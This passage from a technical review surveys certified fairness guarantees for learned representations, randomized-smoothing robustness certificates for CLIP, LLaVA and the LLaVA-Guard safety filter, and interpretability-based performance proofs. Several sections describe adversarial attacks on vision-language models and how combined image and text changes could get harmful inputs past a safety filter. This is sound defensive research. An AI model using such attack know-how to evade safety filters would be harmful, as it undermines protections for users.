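This sum is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A hostile user cannot produce a larger gap by randomising the decisions, because a random rule's gap is an average of the gaps of fixed rules.

The same number measures how well anyone can guess gender from the cell. The best guess is "man" in A and B and "woman" in C, which is right for 80% of men and 40% of women. The average of these rates, called the balanced accuracy, is 60%, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. This link between guessing and deciding, which Ravfogel and colleagues used for linear rules, holds here for every rule.

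### Counting people in cells

FARE, short for "Fairness with Restricted Encoders", limits the encoder to a finite number of outputs, which makes it possible to count how many people from each group receive each output. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their data and gives everyone who reaches the same leaf the same representation. In one tree with six leaves, one leaf held everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science. Training favors leaves in which people have the same task label but the two groups are evenly mixed, and a parameter sets the balance between these aims.

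To compute the certificate, Jovanović and colleagues write the balanced accuracy of the best possible guess as

Σ p(cell) × max( q(men in cell) / 2q(men), q(women in cell) / 2q(women) ),

where p is the share of people in a cell and q is a group's share, either of the cell or of the whole population. They then replace each unknown quantity with an upper limit that holds with high confidence. The training data give limits for the two groups' overall shares. A validation set, which played no part in building the tree, gives limits for the groups' shares of each cell. Both steps use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Finally, they average the cell limits over the people in a test set and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from the true one. The three steps may fail with probabilities of 0.5%, 4%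 and 0.5%. These add up to 5%, so the result S exceeds the true balanced accuracy with 95% confidence, and the certificate is T = 2S − 1.

In the three-cell example with equally large groups, men make up 62.5% of cell A and 50% of cell B, and women make up 66.7% of cell C. If each upper limit is 3 points above the true share, S rises from 0.60 to 0.63 and the certificate rises from 20 to 26 points. With 5,000 people in the test set, the Hoeffding margin adds just under one point.

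The proof requires independent samples from the population, correct group labels and an encoder that stays fixed during certification. Under these conditions, it holds for a distribution of any shape and any kind of classifier that people train later.

### What the certificates cost

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on two sets of US census income data, one covering about 184,000 people from California and the other about 1.6 million nationwide, and on a set of about 218,000 health records. The protected attribute was sex in the census data and age in the health data. All three datasets are tables of numbers and categories, without images or text.

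The most accurate FARE representations cost at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the original data, but tight certificates cost more. In one series of runs, the researchers varied the maximum number of cells under settings that favoured either fairness or accuracy:

| Settings | Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
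| Fairness | 8 | 77.3% | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

In the last two rows, the measured gap falls while the certificate more than doubles. The measured gap is for one ordinary classifier, while the certificate must hold for any later classifier, including a hostile one that can exploit the finer cells. The certificate must also account for the greater uncertainty about groups in small cells.

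In a test on the health data, the usual classifier had a gap of 26.2 points on one representation, and the certified upper limit was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 classifiers of various kinds on that representation, half for accuracy and half to discriminate as much as possible. All stayed below 39.1 points, but some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the usual classifier. Auditing a single type of classifier can therefore understate unfairness even when users aren't trying to discriminate.

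When the researchers reused health representations for new prediction tasks, the certificates were often loose, reaching 73 points in the worst cases. For one task, choosing a representation with a certificate of 12 points instead of 48 reduced accuracy from 67.4% to 63.0%.

FARE can also certify equalized odds by repeating the calculation among people with the same true label. This requires the producer to know the task in advance and have labels for it. These certificates also loosened faster as accuracy rose.

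### Why continuous embeddings defeat this method

A CLIP embedding is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and two different photographs almost never have the same embedding. If each photograph is its own cell, every cell in the sample contains one person, so the two groups appear not to overlap.

A better estimator would not solve this problem. In one hypothetical population, men and women have exactly the same smooth distribution of embeddings, so the true worst-case gap is zero. A second population is built by drawing an enormous number of points from that distribution and assigning each at random to men or to women. A classifier with every point's assignment built in could identify everyone's gender in the second population, so the worst-case gap there is 100 points. A sample from the second population looks just like a sample from the first unless it contains the same point twice, which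 is very unlikely if the population has enough points. A method that gives a valid bound for the second population must therefore almost always report 100 points for the first as well. Rounding the embeddings to a computer's precision makes the number of possible values finite, but that number is still far larger than the size of any sample.

A useful bound needs either fewer outputs or further assumptions. Jovanović and colleagues review earlier methods that assume a known or smooth density, a mixture of bell curves, or a limited family of later classifiers. If the assumption is wrong, the certificate may be wrong too. Training a strong attacker does not solve the problem, because it shows only that the worst-case gap is at least as large as the gap the attacker found.

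### Guarantees with a threshold chosen in advance

The certificate FARE computes depends on its tree. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) instead lets the user set the threshold, ε, first. A representation is ε-fair if no classifier using it, for any task, has a demographic parity gap above ε. The probability that the paper's framework, FRG, returns an unfair representation must be at most δ, and FRG may also return "No Solution Found".

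FRG splits the data in two. It uses the first part to train an encoder to be informative and fair, and the second, held-out part to test whether the encoder is ε-fair. If the encoder fails, FRG stops rather than testing another, because repeated tests on the same held-out data would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by luck.

The probability δ applies to all runs, including those that return nothing. If FRG returned an encoder in only 20% of runs, and an unfair one in 10% of all runs, it would meet δ = 0.1 even though half of the encoders it returned were unfair. A user therefore also needs to know how often FRG returns an encoder.

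The 2023 version relies on mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the attribute. A theorem from earlier work shows that low mutual information implies a small gap for every classifier. FRG cannot compute mutual information exactly, so it tests an upper bound. This method doesn't require finding the best attacker, but its bounds are very conservative. On Adult, a census dataset, a threshold of ε = 0.2 required mutual information to stay below about 0.0044. The resulting classifiers had gaps near zero, far below the permitted 20 points, but predicted income relatively poorly.

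The researchers therefore loosened the limit for their main comparisons. For a stricter threshold of ε = 0.08, they allowed an estimated 0.32 on Adult, more than 70 times the earlier limit. They made a similar adjustment in the method's only image experiment, which used UTK-Face, a dataset of face photographs, with ethnicity as the protected attribute and gender and age as the prediction tasks. The gap exceeded 8 points in at most 10% of their test runs on either dataset, but they state that the formal guarantee no longer holds after the adjustment, so the image experiment has no certificate.

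### Replacing the bound with an attacker

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, replace the mutual information bound with an adversary, a model trained to predict the protected attribute from the representation. They prove that, for yes-or-no decisions and two groups,

demographic parity gap = |covariance of decision and group| / variance of group.

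In the three-cell example with equal groups, accepting only cell A gives 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, as before. The adversary with the largest covariance is therefore the most unfair classifier. The new FRG trains an adversary on the first part of the data, measures its gap on the held-out part and calculates a confidence interval for that gap. FRG returns the encoder only if the whole interval lies within ε of zero.

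The proof assumes independent samples, enough data for Student's t-test to be accurate, and an optimal adversary. The last assumption is the weakest. If the trained adversary finds a gap of 5 points and a better one would find 15, more held-out data would narrow the interval around 5 and make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Without further assumptions, no finite sample can establish that an adversary is optimal for a continuous representation, as the example of the two populations shows. Audits of erased CLIP embeddings by He and colleagues showed that the choice of adversary also matters in practice.

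Luo and colleagues tested the 2025 version on three tabular datasets of 41,000 to 195,000 people: Adult, health records and census incomes from California. They set δ to 0.1 and varied ε from 0.04 to 0.16 on the first two and from 0.16 to 0.48 on the third, where the protected attribute was marital status with five categories. FRG kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of runs and found a solution in at least 90%. But each setting had only 20 runs, and even 20 successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

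FARE also met the thresholds, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and FRG tended to predict better when ε was small. Luo and colleagues count this in FRG's favour. But part of the difference arises because FRG's interval describes only one trained attacker, while FARE's bound also covers attackers that nobody has trained.

Very strict thresholds left little useful information in the representations. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, FRG either found no solution or returned representations that predicted income with an AUROC of 0.59 or no better than chance. Some loss is unavoidable because the true income labels in Adult have a demographic parity gap of 26 points.

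### When the population changes

Certificates of this kind hold for the population that supplied the data. If each group's distribution of representations moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.1, any classifier's acceptance rate can change by at most 10 points in each group. The worst case is that the rates move in opposite directions:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
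| Certified population | 43% | 40% | 3 points |
| New population | 53% | 30% | 23 points |

A certified gap of 3 points can therefore become 23. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove a general version, in which the gap grows by at most a constant times each group's shift. The constant is 1 when shift is measured by total variation. Changes in the groups' relative sizes do not affect the gap, because it compares rates within each group. They also trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data and applied them to 2018 data, where both accuracy and demographic parity could get worse.

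A shift of 0.1 is easy to reach, for example if a hospital replaced a tenth of its cameras and the new images had embeddings unlike any of the old ones. If every photograph became slightly brighter, every embedding might move a little. The total variation distance could then approach 1, making the bound vacuous, even though no person would notice the change.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi's *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data have to move to turn one distribution into another, so a slight brightening counts as a small shift. They certify the largest gap of a fixed classifier over all populations within a chosen distance, provided that few people lie close to its decision boundary and that the mix of groups and true labels stays the same. This approach does not extend to every later classifier, because a hostile user could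 place the boundary between the old embeddings and the new ones. Ehyaei and colleagues also found that a fixed classifier's measured fairness varied widely across repeated samples of 1,000 people from the same dataset.

FARE's cells offer some protection, since a change that leaves everyone in the same cell has no effect. Jovanović and colleagues fitted FARE to Californian data from 2015 and saw some degradation on data from 2016. Recomputing the certificate with a sample from the new population is a more reliable remedy. It requires people's protected attributes, but no task labels or changes to the encoder.

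### CLIP embeddings and steered models

The direct way to certify CLIP would be to sort its embeddings into a fixed number of clusters and release only each image's cluster. FARE's calculation works for any such encoder. Jovanović and colleagues tried k-means clustering on the Californian data, but both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than with their fair trees. Someone would have to develop a clustering method for images that mixes the groups while preserving useful content.

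Sample size is another obstacle. Suppose a hospital has 11,000 labelled images from two equally large groups, and the clusters reveal nothing about the attribute. Even if the hospital used all the images to count the groups in each cluster, FARE's allowance for sampling error would give a certificate of about 7 points with 5 clusters and about 28 points with 50. Fifty clusters are also very few for CLIP, because all images in a cluster would get the same answer to any question.

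The difficulty is greater for LLaVA, which uses a separate vector for each patch of the image. If an image had 256 patches and each vector could take only two values, there would still be 2²⁵⁶ possible representations. The producer would have to restrict the representation of the image as a whole and make sure the language model had no other source of information about the protected attribute, such as the user's question.

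Steering with a fixed vector cannot improve this kind of certificate, because anyone can undo the shift by subtracting αv. The total variation distance between the groups is unchanged, and so is the largest gap a later classifier could produce. Steering may still make a particular model's answers fairer, but it does not reduce the gap that an adversarial classifier trained on the steered representations could achieve. Projection discards information and can reduce the distance, but the remaining dimensions are continuous, so the sampling problem remains.

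Recent work on vision-language models certifies other properties. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) edit CLIP's embeddings without training or labelled data. They take the difference between the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and shrink the part of each embedding that lies along it. Their theorem limits how much the edit can reduce the embeddings' usefulness. For example, if that part has length 0.2 in both an image and a caption embedding, the edit can change their similarity by at most about 0.40. Lian and colleagues define fairness as equal similarity to the group prompts and report improvements in classification, image search and image generation. However, the theorem does not bound the parity gap of later classifiers, because two groups of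 images can be equally similar to those prompts and still differ in other directions.

Measured improvements can also be uncertain. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) trained linear probes on CLIP's image features before and after fine-tuning on a medical dataset. Fine-tuning reduced the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps for ethnicity and language, but the performance scores varied so much that the evidence of an overall benefit was weak. Such probes can reveal unfairness, but they cannot rule out that another classifier trained on the same features would be less fair.

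In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) certify a model's answers instead of its representations. They argue that methods that analyse a network's internal calculations do not scale to modern language and vision-language models, so they treat the model as a black box. A user writes a program that defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it and checks each answer. A Clopper-Pearson interval then bounds the probability of acceptable behaviour. In simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain, they found with high confidence that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time. The language used to write these programs can also express fairness tests for language models, but the certificates for vision-language models concern driving safety.

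A developer could apply this method to a steered model without knowing how the steering works. The certificate would cover that model's answers to prompts from the stated distribution. The developer would need a new certificate after changing the steering vector or moving to a different population.

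## Robustness certificates for image encoders

A robustness certificate usually covers one image and every change to it within the certified radius, whereas a fairness certificate covers a population. Researchers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure the length of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

### Voting over noisy copies

A neural network's output is hard to bound directly because it can jump between two almost identical images. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, uses the network to classify many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. An attacker who changes the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small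 compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the share of votes for each label can change only a little.

If the winning label has a probability p above 1/2, the vote stays the same for every change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The formula comes from the worst network consistent with p. That network changes its label at a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the image's side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away. The proof covers every possible network and needs no knowledge of its internal workings, unlike proofs built from an explanation of the model.

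Nobody can compute p exactly, so a sound certificate uses a lower confidence limit from a sample. If all n copies receive the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 10,000 copies the limit is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6 when σ = 0.5. For 100 copies it is 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. For 8 copies it is 0.42, which is too low to certify any radius.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, applied this method to CLIP. Each new wording of CLIP's prompts creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate. Even two sets of prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.98 could give the winning label very different probabilities on the same image. But the noisy image embeddings do not depend on the prompts, so the researchers stored 100,000 per image and reused them. Certifying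 an image for a new set of prompts then took 1.4 seconds instead of 67, with identical results. A faster version drew embeddings from a fitted Gaussian distribution, but it sometimes overstated the radius, so it does not give a true certificate.

CLIP's accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased, because OpenAI had trained it on clean images. Nirala and colleagues measured their certified radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which resizes and rescales the image, and found that certification in the original image space was very limited. The choice of space matters because enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels wide turns each pixel into about 49, which makes the Euclidean length of the same change about seven times greater.

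### Averaging embeddings

A vote certifies one set of labels at a time. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, instead seek a certificate for the encoder that several tasks could share. They scale each embedding f(x) to length 1 and replace it with the average embedding of many noisy copies, f̂(x). They then measure how well the encoder withstands noise:

S = ½ (1 + average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x))

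The score S is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the embedding. Their theorem states that if an attacker turns x into x′ with a change of length at most ε, then

cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. Suppose the noisy embeddings have an average similarity of 0.90 to the clean one, so that S = 0.95, and let σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Then Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.145. Since Φ(1.145) is 0.874, the attacked embedding must keep a similarity of at least 2 × 0.874 − 1, or about 0.75.

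The proof extends the argument about votes by treating each noisy copy's similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as a partial vote for the clean embedding. Among all scores with average S, an attacker can lower the average fastest when the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, so this worst case gives the bound.

Xia and colleagues also calculate the radius within which the similarity stays at or above 0.5:

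R = σ (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

In the example this is 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.49.

Ordinary encoders handle noise too poorly for this to work well. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoising network in front of the encoder and another small network behind it, which moves noisy embeddings back towards clean ones. They leave the encoder itself unchanged. With σ = 0.5, these additions greatly increased the certified radii of CLIP and two similar encoders:

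| Encoder | Average radius without the added networks | Average radius with them | Images certified at ε = 0.25 | Images certified at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.10 | 0.46 | 94% | 37% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 98% | 56% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.01 | 0.36 | 74% | 22% |

The last two columns show results for the encoders with the added networks. Xia and colleagues trained these networks on 5,000 images from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes. Unlike a fairness certificate, a radius computed for one image is valid regardless of the population the image came from. But the denoiser may work less well on unfamiliar images, which would make the radii for those images smaller.

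The theorem holds for any encoder, including a steered one. A certificate for a steered encoder would bound how far an attack could move the steered embedding, but it would not show that the steering had its intended effect.

### From embeddings to decisions

An attack can change CLIP's choice from caption y to a rival k only by moving the image embedding across the boundary where it is equally similar to both. The highest similarity between the clean embedding and any point on that boundary is

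γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

where a_y and a_k are the image's similarities to the two captions and ρ is the captions' similarity to each other. If the theorem guarantees a similarity above γ for every rival, the choice cannot change. Two hypothetical cases with S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5 show how much depends on the competition:

| | Well-separated classes | Crowded captions |
|---|---|---|
| Image's similarity to the right answer | 0.90 | 0.30 |
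| Image's similarity to the closest rival | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Similarity between the two answers | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Threshold γ | 0.833 | 0.997 |
| Certified radius | 0.13 | None |

In the second case, noise alone reduces the average similarity to 0.90, below the 0.997 threshold, so the method cannot certify the choice even without an attack.

COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, contains many captions that overlap in meaning. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of COCO's test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the choice is both correct and provably unchanged. With noise of σ = 0.5, it was 26.8% at ε = 0 and 3.6% at ε = 0.5. Halving the noise raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 to 9.3%.

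On ImageNet, the new method gave CLIP a certified accuracy of 72.6% at ε = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, compared with 95.9% ordinary accuracy on clean images. A standard vote over noisy copies achieved 73.3%, only slightly more. But this test used only the 50 classes on which Xia and colleagues had trained the added networks. It also used a small classification layer that they trained for the purpose.

The ImageNet radii are too large to follow from the scores of the embeddings alone. Since γ cannot be below 0, the radius for a decision can exceed the radius for similarity 0.5 by at most 0.34 when σ = 0.5. This would limit the average radius to about 0.79 for CLIP and 0.85 for SigLIP 2, but Xia and colleagues report 0.82 and 1.14. They evidently measured S at the output of the trained layer, which is less sensitive to noise. If so, the certificate covers only that classifier and not other tasks that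 use the same encoder.

### Ten thousand samples and eight

Xia and colleagues estimated S from 10,000 noisy copies per image. They used a lower confidence limit for the standard vote, but for their own method they inserted the estimate of S directly into the formula. The certificates for their method therefore do not account for sampling error and have no stated confidence level.

At this sample size, the omission is easy to fix. By Hoeffding's inequality, subtracting 0.019 from the estimate gives a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. In the example, S would fall from 0.95 to 0.931 and the radius from 0.49 to 0.41. The inequality allows for the largest possible variation in the scores, so a more refined bound would probably reduce both values by less.

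The theorem concerns the exact average over all possible noise, but the tests with LLaVA averaged only eight noisy copies. In the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality allows, the average score of eight copies could fall 0.43 below its expected value about 5% of the time. The guaranteed similarity of 0.75 would then no longer ensure even a positive similarity. Under one attack, the average similarity was 0.590 with eight copies and 0.609 with 64, so eight copies capture most of the average benefit, though this does not rule out failures on individual images.

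### What LLaVA writes

None of these certificates covers LLaVA's written answers. In CLIP, a simple formula connects the embeddings to the choice of caption, but no such formula connects LLaVA's visual tokens to its answer. Xia and colleagues have no bound on how much the language model can amplify a change in the tokens, so they test the answers by experiment.

Even a simple comparison of similarities can change considerably within the bound. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its caption. If an attack leaves the image's embedding with a similarity of 0.75 to the clean embedding, its similarity to the caption could be anything from −0.41 to 0.86.

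Written answers can be certified by sorting them into classes. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep a harmful request fixed, add noise to the accompanying image and let LLaVA 1.6 answer each noisy copy. A second language model judges each answer harmful or harmless, and standard randomized smoothing then certifies the majority verdict. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 halved the radius but took only 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a normal answer. Some requests could not be certified because the model mostly gave harmful answers.

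This certificate covers the majority verdict, not individual answers. If 70% of the noisy copies lead to a refusal, the verdict is "harmless", but a user shown one answer at random would still get a harmful one 30% of the time.

The certificate also depends on the judge's errors. Seferis and colleagues prove that it remains valid if the judge errs less than half the time, but they assume that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Suppose that half the answers are harmful, and that the judge labels a fifth of those as harmless but labels every harmless answer correctly. It would then label 60% of the answers as harmless, and the method would certify a radius of 0.13 when the correct radius is zero.

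The experiments by Xia and colleagues use attacks that make the model describe a different image of the attacker's choice. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 16/255. As baselines, they use encoders trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. One of these is called FARE but is unrelated to the fairness method of that name, and the other is TeCoA. The results for LLaVA-1.5's captions under two of the attacks were:

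| Encoder | No attack | M-Attack | FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| Smoothed, with the added networks | 92% | 63% | 65% |
| Adversarially trained (FARE) | 85% | 44% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained (TeCoA) | 76% | 51% | 21% |

A caption counted as correct if its automatic similarity score against the original model's caption for the clean image was high enough. The test used only 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 63% result is about 53% to 72%, but the improvement over 1% is far too large to be due to chance. Under M-Attack, smoothing also reduced the share of captions that matched the attacker's chosen image from 93% to 3%. In an image classification test under FOA, averaging over noise alone raised accuracy from 3.8% to 70.4%, and the added networks raised it to 87.2%.

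Combining smoothing with adversarial training gave the best result against larger changes. When Xia and colleagues doubled the permitted change to 32/255 in the classification test, the original encoder with smoothing scored 35.2% under FOA. The adversarially trained FARE encoder scored 10.4% alone and 48.4% with smoothing.

These figures are for particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. In a separate test on CLIP's embeddings, Xia and colleagues used two standard attack algorithms, each with a permitted length of 8. 79.8% of the attacked images kept a similarity of at least 0.5 under the weaker algorithm, but only 5.4% did under the stronger one. The attackers in the LLaVA tests had full access to the encoder and the added networks, but Xia and colleagues kept the attack settings that earlier researchers had chosen for models without this defence.

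### How small the certified changes are

The LLaVA tests also permit much larger changes than the certificates cover. A 224-pixel colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a length of √150,528 × 16/255, or about 24. The following table compares this with other changes:

| Change to a 224-pixel image | Length |
|---|---|
| Average certified radius for CLIP's embedding, σ = 0.25 | 0.27 |
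| Average certified radius for CLIP's embedding, σ = 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Every value changes by one step of brightness (1/255) | 1.5 |
| A badge over 1% of the image changes each value there by half its range | 19 |
| Every value changes by 16/255 | 24 |

The LLaVA tests used σ = 0.25 and allowed attacks about 90 times as large as CLIP's average certified radius at that noise level. The theorem therefore covers almost none of the improvement from 1% to 63%. The average radius for embeddings is at most 0.6 for each of the three encoders. The ImageNet classification radii are larger, averaging at most 1.14, but that is still smaller than the change from shifting every pixel by one brightness step.

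A larger σ scales up the radius but also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers S. Better denoising can ease this conflict, as the added networks show. However, certifying a length of 24 with σ = 0.5 would require a score S more than 48 standard deviations up the normal curve, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

### Changing the image and the text together

An attacker may also control the text that accompanies an image, and separate certificates for images and text do not combine into a joint one. Suppose a safety filter flags 80% of an input's noisy copies as unsafe and blocks the input if it flags more than half. A permitted change to the image might lower that share to 60%, and so might a permitted change to the text. Each certificate would be valid, but both changes together could lower the share to 40% and let the input through.

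Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate. They add Gaussian noise to the image and replace each token, a word or part of a word, with a random one with probability β. In their main test the attacker can only add tokens at the end, so only that part of the text receives noise. For every noisy input, they compare its probability under the attacked input with its probability under the original:

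likelihood ratio = (ratio for the text) × (ratio for the image)

The worst classifier flags only the noisy inputs whose ratio is below a cut-off, since these are relatively rare after the attack. Its cut-off is the one at which it flags the original input as often as the real filter does. The certified lower bound is the rate at which it flags the attacked input. With text alone, the ratio takes only a few values, so often no cut-off matches the real filter's rate exactly. The image noise spreads these values out, so exactly one cut-off works.

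Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that labels inputs "safe" or "unsafe". They used memes whose image and text are harmless separately but hateful together. On about 100 memes that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.99 for attacks on the image alone and 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token. The average text budget was 3.07 added tokens.

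These radii are much larger than those for CLIP, mainly because the filter has a very low threshold. It blocks an input if it flags more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies, or about 1 in 22,000. With σ = 1, an image flagged in half its noisy copies would have a radius of zero under a majority vote, but 3.9 under this rule. Certifying the text also requires this low threshold. With β = 0.25, noise replaces a single added token in only a quarter of the copies. In the worst case the filter flags only those copies, so a majority vote could not in practice certify even one added token.

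The threshold weakens the guarantee, although Delattre and colleagues regard it as conservative because an attacker has to suppress almost every flag. When they attacked the filter within its certified limits, it classified about 74% of the noisy copies as safe. This does not violate the certificate, but a majority vote would have let the inputs through.

The rule would also be hard to apply in a real filter. With 10,000 copies, an attacked input at the threshold would produce no flags about 63% of the time. The certificate does not limit false alarms either, and harmless inputs could easily exceed such a low threshold.

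Attackers who can replace words anywhere in the text are harder to defend against, and the average certified budget for this attack was only 0.33 tokens. Random replacements throughout the text also destroyed much of its meaning, reducing the filter's accuracy to 34% with β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead certify predictions against an attacker who can change a limited number of input elements by any amount. Their method repeatedly makes a prediction from a small random part of each input, then takes a vote. They tested it on recognising emotions from video with sound and on finding the road in camera and depth images, but not on vision-language models. For emotion recognition, each random selection keeps 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight of each, about 61% of the selections contain no changed frame.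 For more than 40% of the test videos, the prediction was correct and certified against such an attack.

Certified accuracy fell to zero with ten changed frames of each kind because Wang and colleagues took too few samples. With that many changed frames, the theorem requires the winning emotion to lead by about 93 percentage points. They took 100 samples per video, and even a unanimous vote among 100 establishes a lead of at most about 91 points at their confidence level.

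Keeping random parts works when the evidence is spread widely, as it is across a video's frames. In the hateful memes, a few words and one part of the image may carry the meaning together. Delattre and colleagues tried a similar method on 100 of these memes and could certify none, even when it kept half of the text and half of the image. The filter flagged 12% of those reduced inputs on average, so at least some memes were above the 0.0046% threshold and still weren't certified. Delattre and colleagues must therefore have held this method to a stricter standard than their own.

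### Changes that length does not capture

A limit on length poorly captures many of the changes that matter in use. Moving the camera slightly or turning on a lamp can change almost every pixel without changing the meaning of the scene, while a misleading name badge changes the meaning by altering only a small part of the image. MMCert's limit on the number of changed elements suits such local changes better, but only if they are small enough. Seferis and colleagues note that researchers have extended smoothing to geometric transformations, for example by adding noise to the angle of a rotation. Each of these certificates covers only the transformations its designers specified.

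Robustness certificates do not show that a model still works under distribution shift. A hospital can compute a certificate for every image from a new scanner, but each one only compares the model's output on that image with its output on altered versions, and the model could be wrong about all of them. Certified accuracy does count correct answers, but only on labelled test images, and it may be lower on images from elsewhere.

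A stable answer can also be unfair. If CLIP labels a photograph of a female doctor "nurse", smoothing can certify that no small change to the photograph will alter the label. An encoder could have large certified radii for images of both men and women and still mislabel female doctors as nurses more often than male doctors.

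## Proofs of performance built from an explanation of the model

The most literal way to turn transparency into a guarantee is to explain how a network computes its answers and then use that explanation to prove how well it performs. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, needs no explanation of the network it certifies. Mechanistic interpretability provides the explanation by reverse-engineering a trained network's calculations from its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries this approach on a very simple task, finding the largest of K numbers.

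Their theorems have the form

average score of the model over a stated distribution of inputs ≥ b

The score can be anything with a formal definition. Gross and colleagues used accuracy and gave every input the same probability. A program calculates b from the model's weights, and a written argument shows that b never exceeds the true average, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs, and it excludes the time researchers spend studying the network.

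### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with one layer and about 8,300 parameters. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which gave the right answer 99.92% of the time on average.

The brute-force proof runs a model on all 64⁴ sequences of four numbers, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ sequences, too many to run.

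To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out what the models do. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that receives the most. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers has little effect. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 48, the number 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48 and far more than the other two.

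This understanding reduces the number of cases in two stages. The attention step takes a weighted average of what each number contributes, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't interfere with the answer more than copies of the worst one would. If a model is right when 50 and a final 48 appear with copies of 12 or with copies of 7, it is also right when they appear with a mix of 12 and 7. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these, each in a few versions. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

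The next stage uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. This allows the proof to group all numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for what the model copies from them. The proof also bounds separate parts of the network independently, so each calculation involves at most pairs of numbers. Further shortcuts avoid multiplying out some of the network's matrices. They save little computation in such a small network, but they slow its growth as networks get larger.

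| Cases that the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, with further shortcuts | 2 million | 28.3% |

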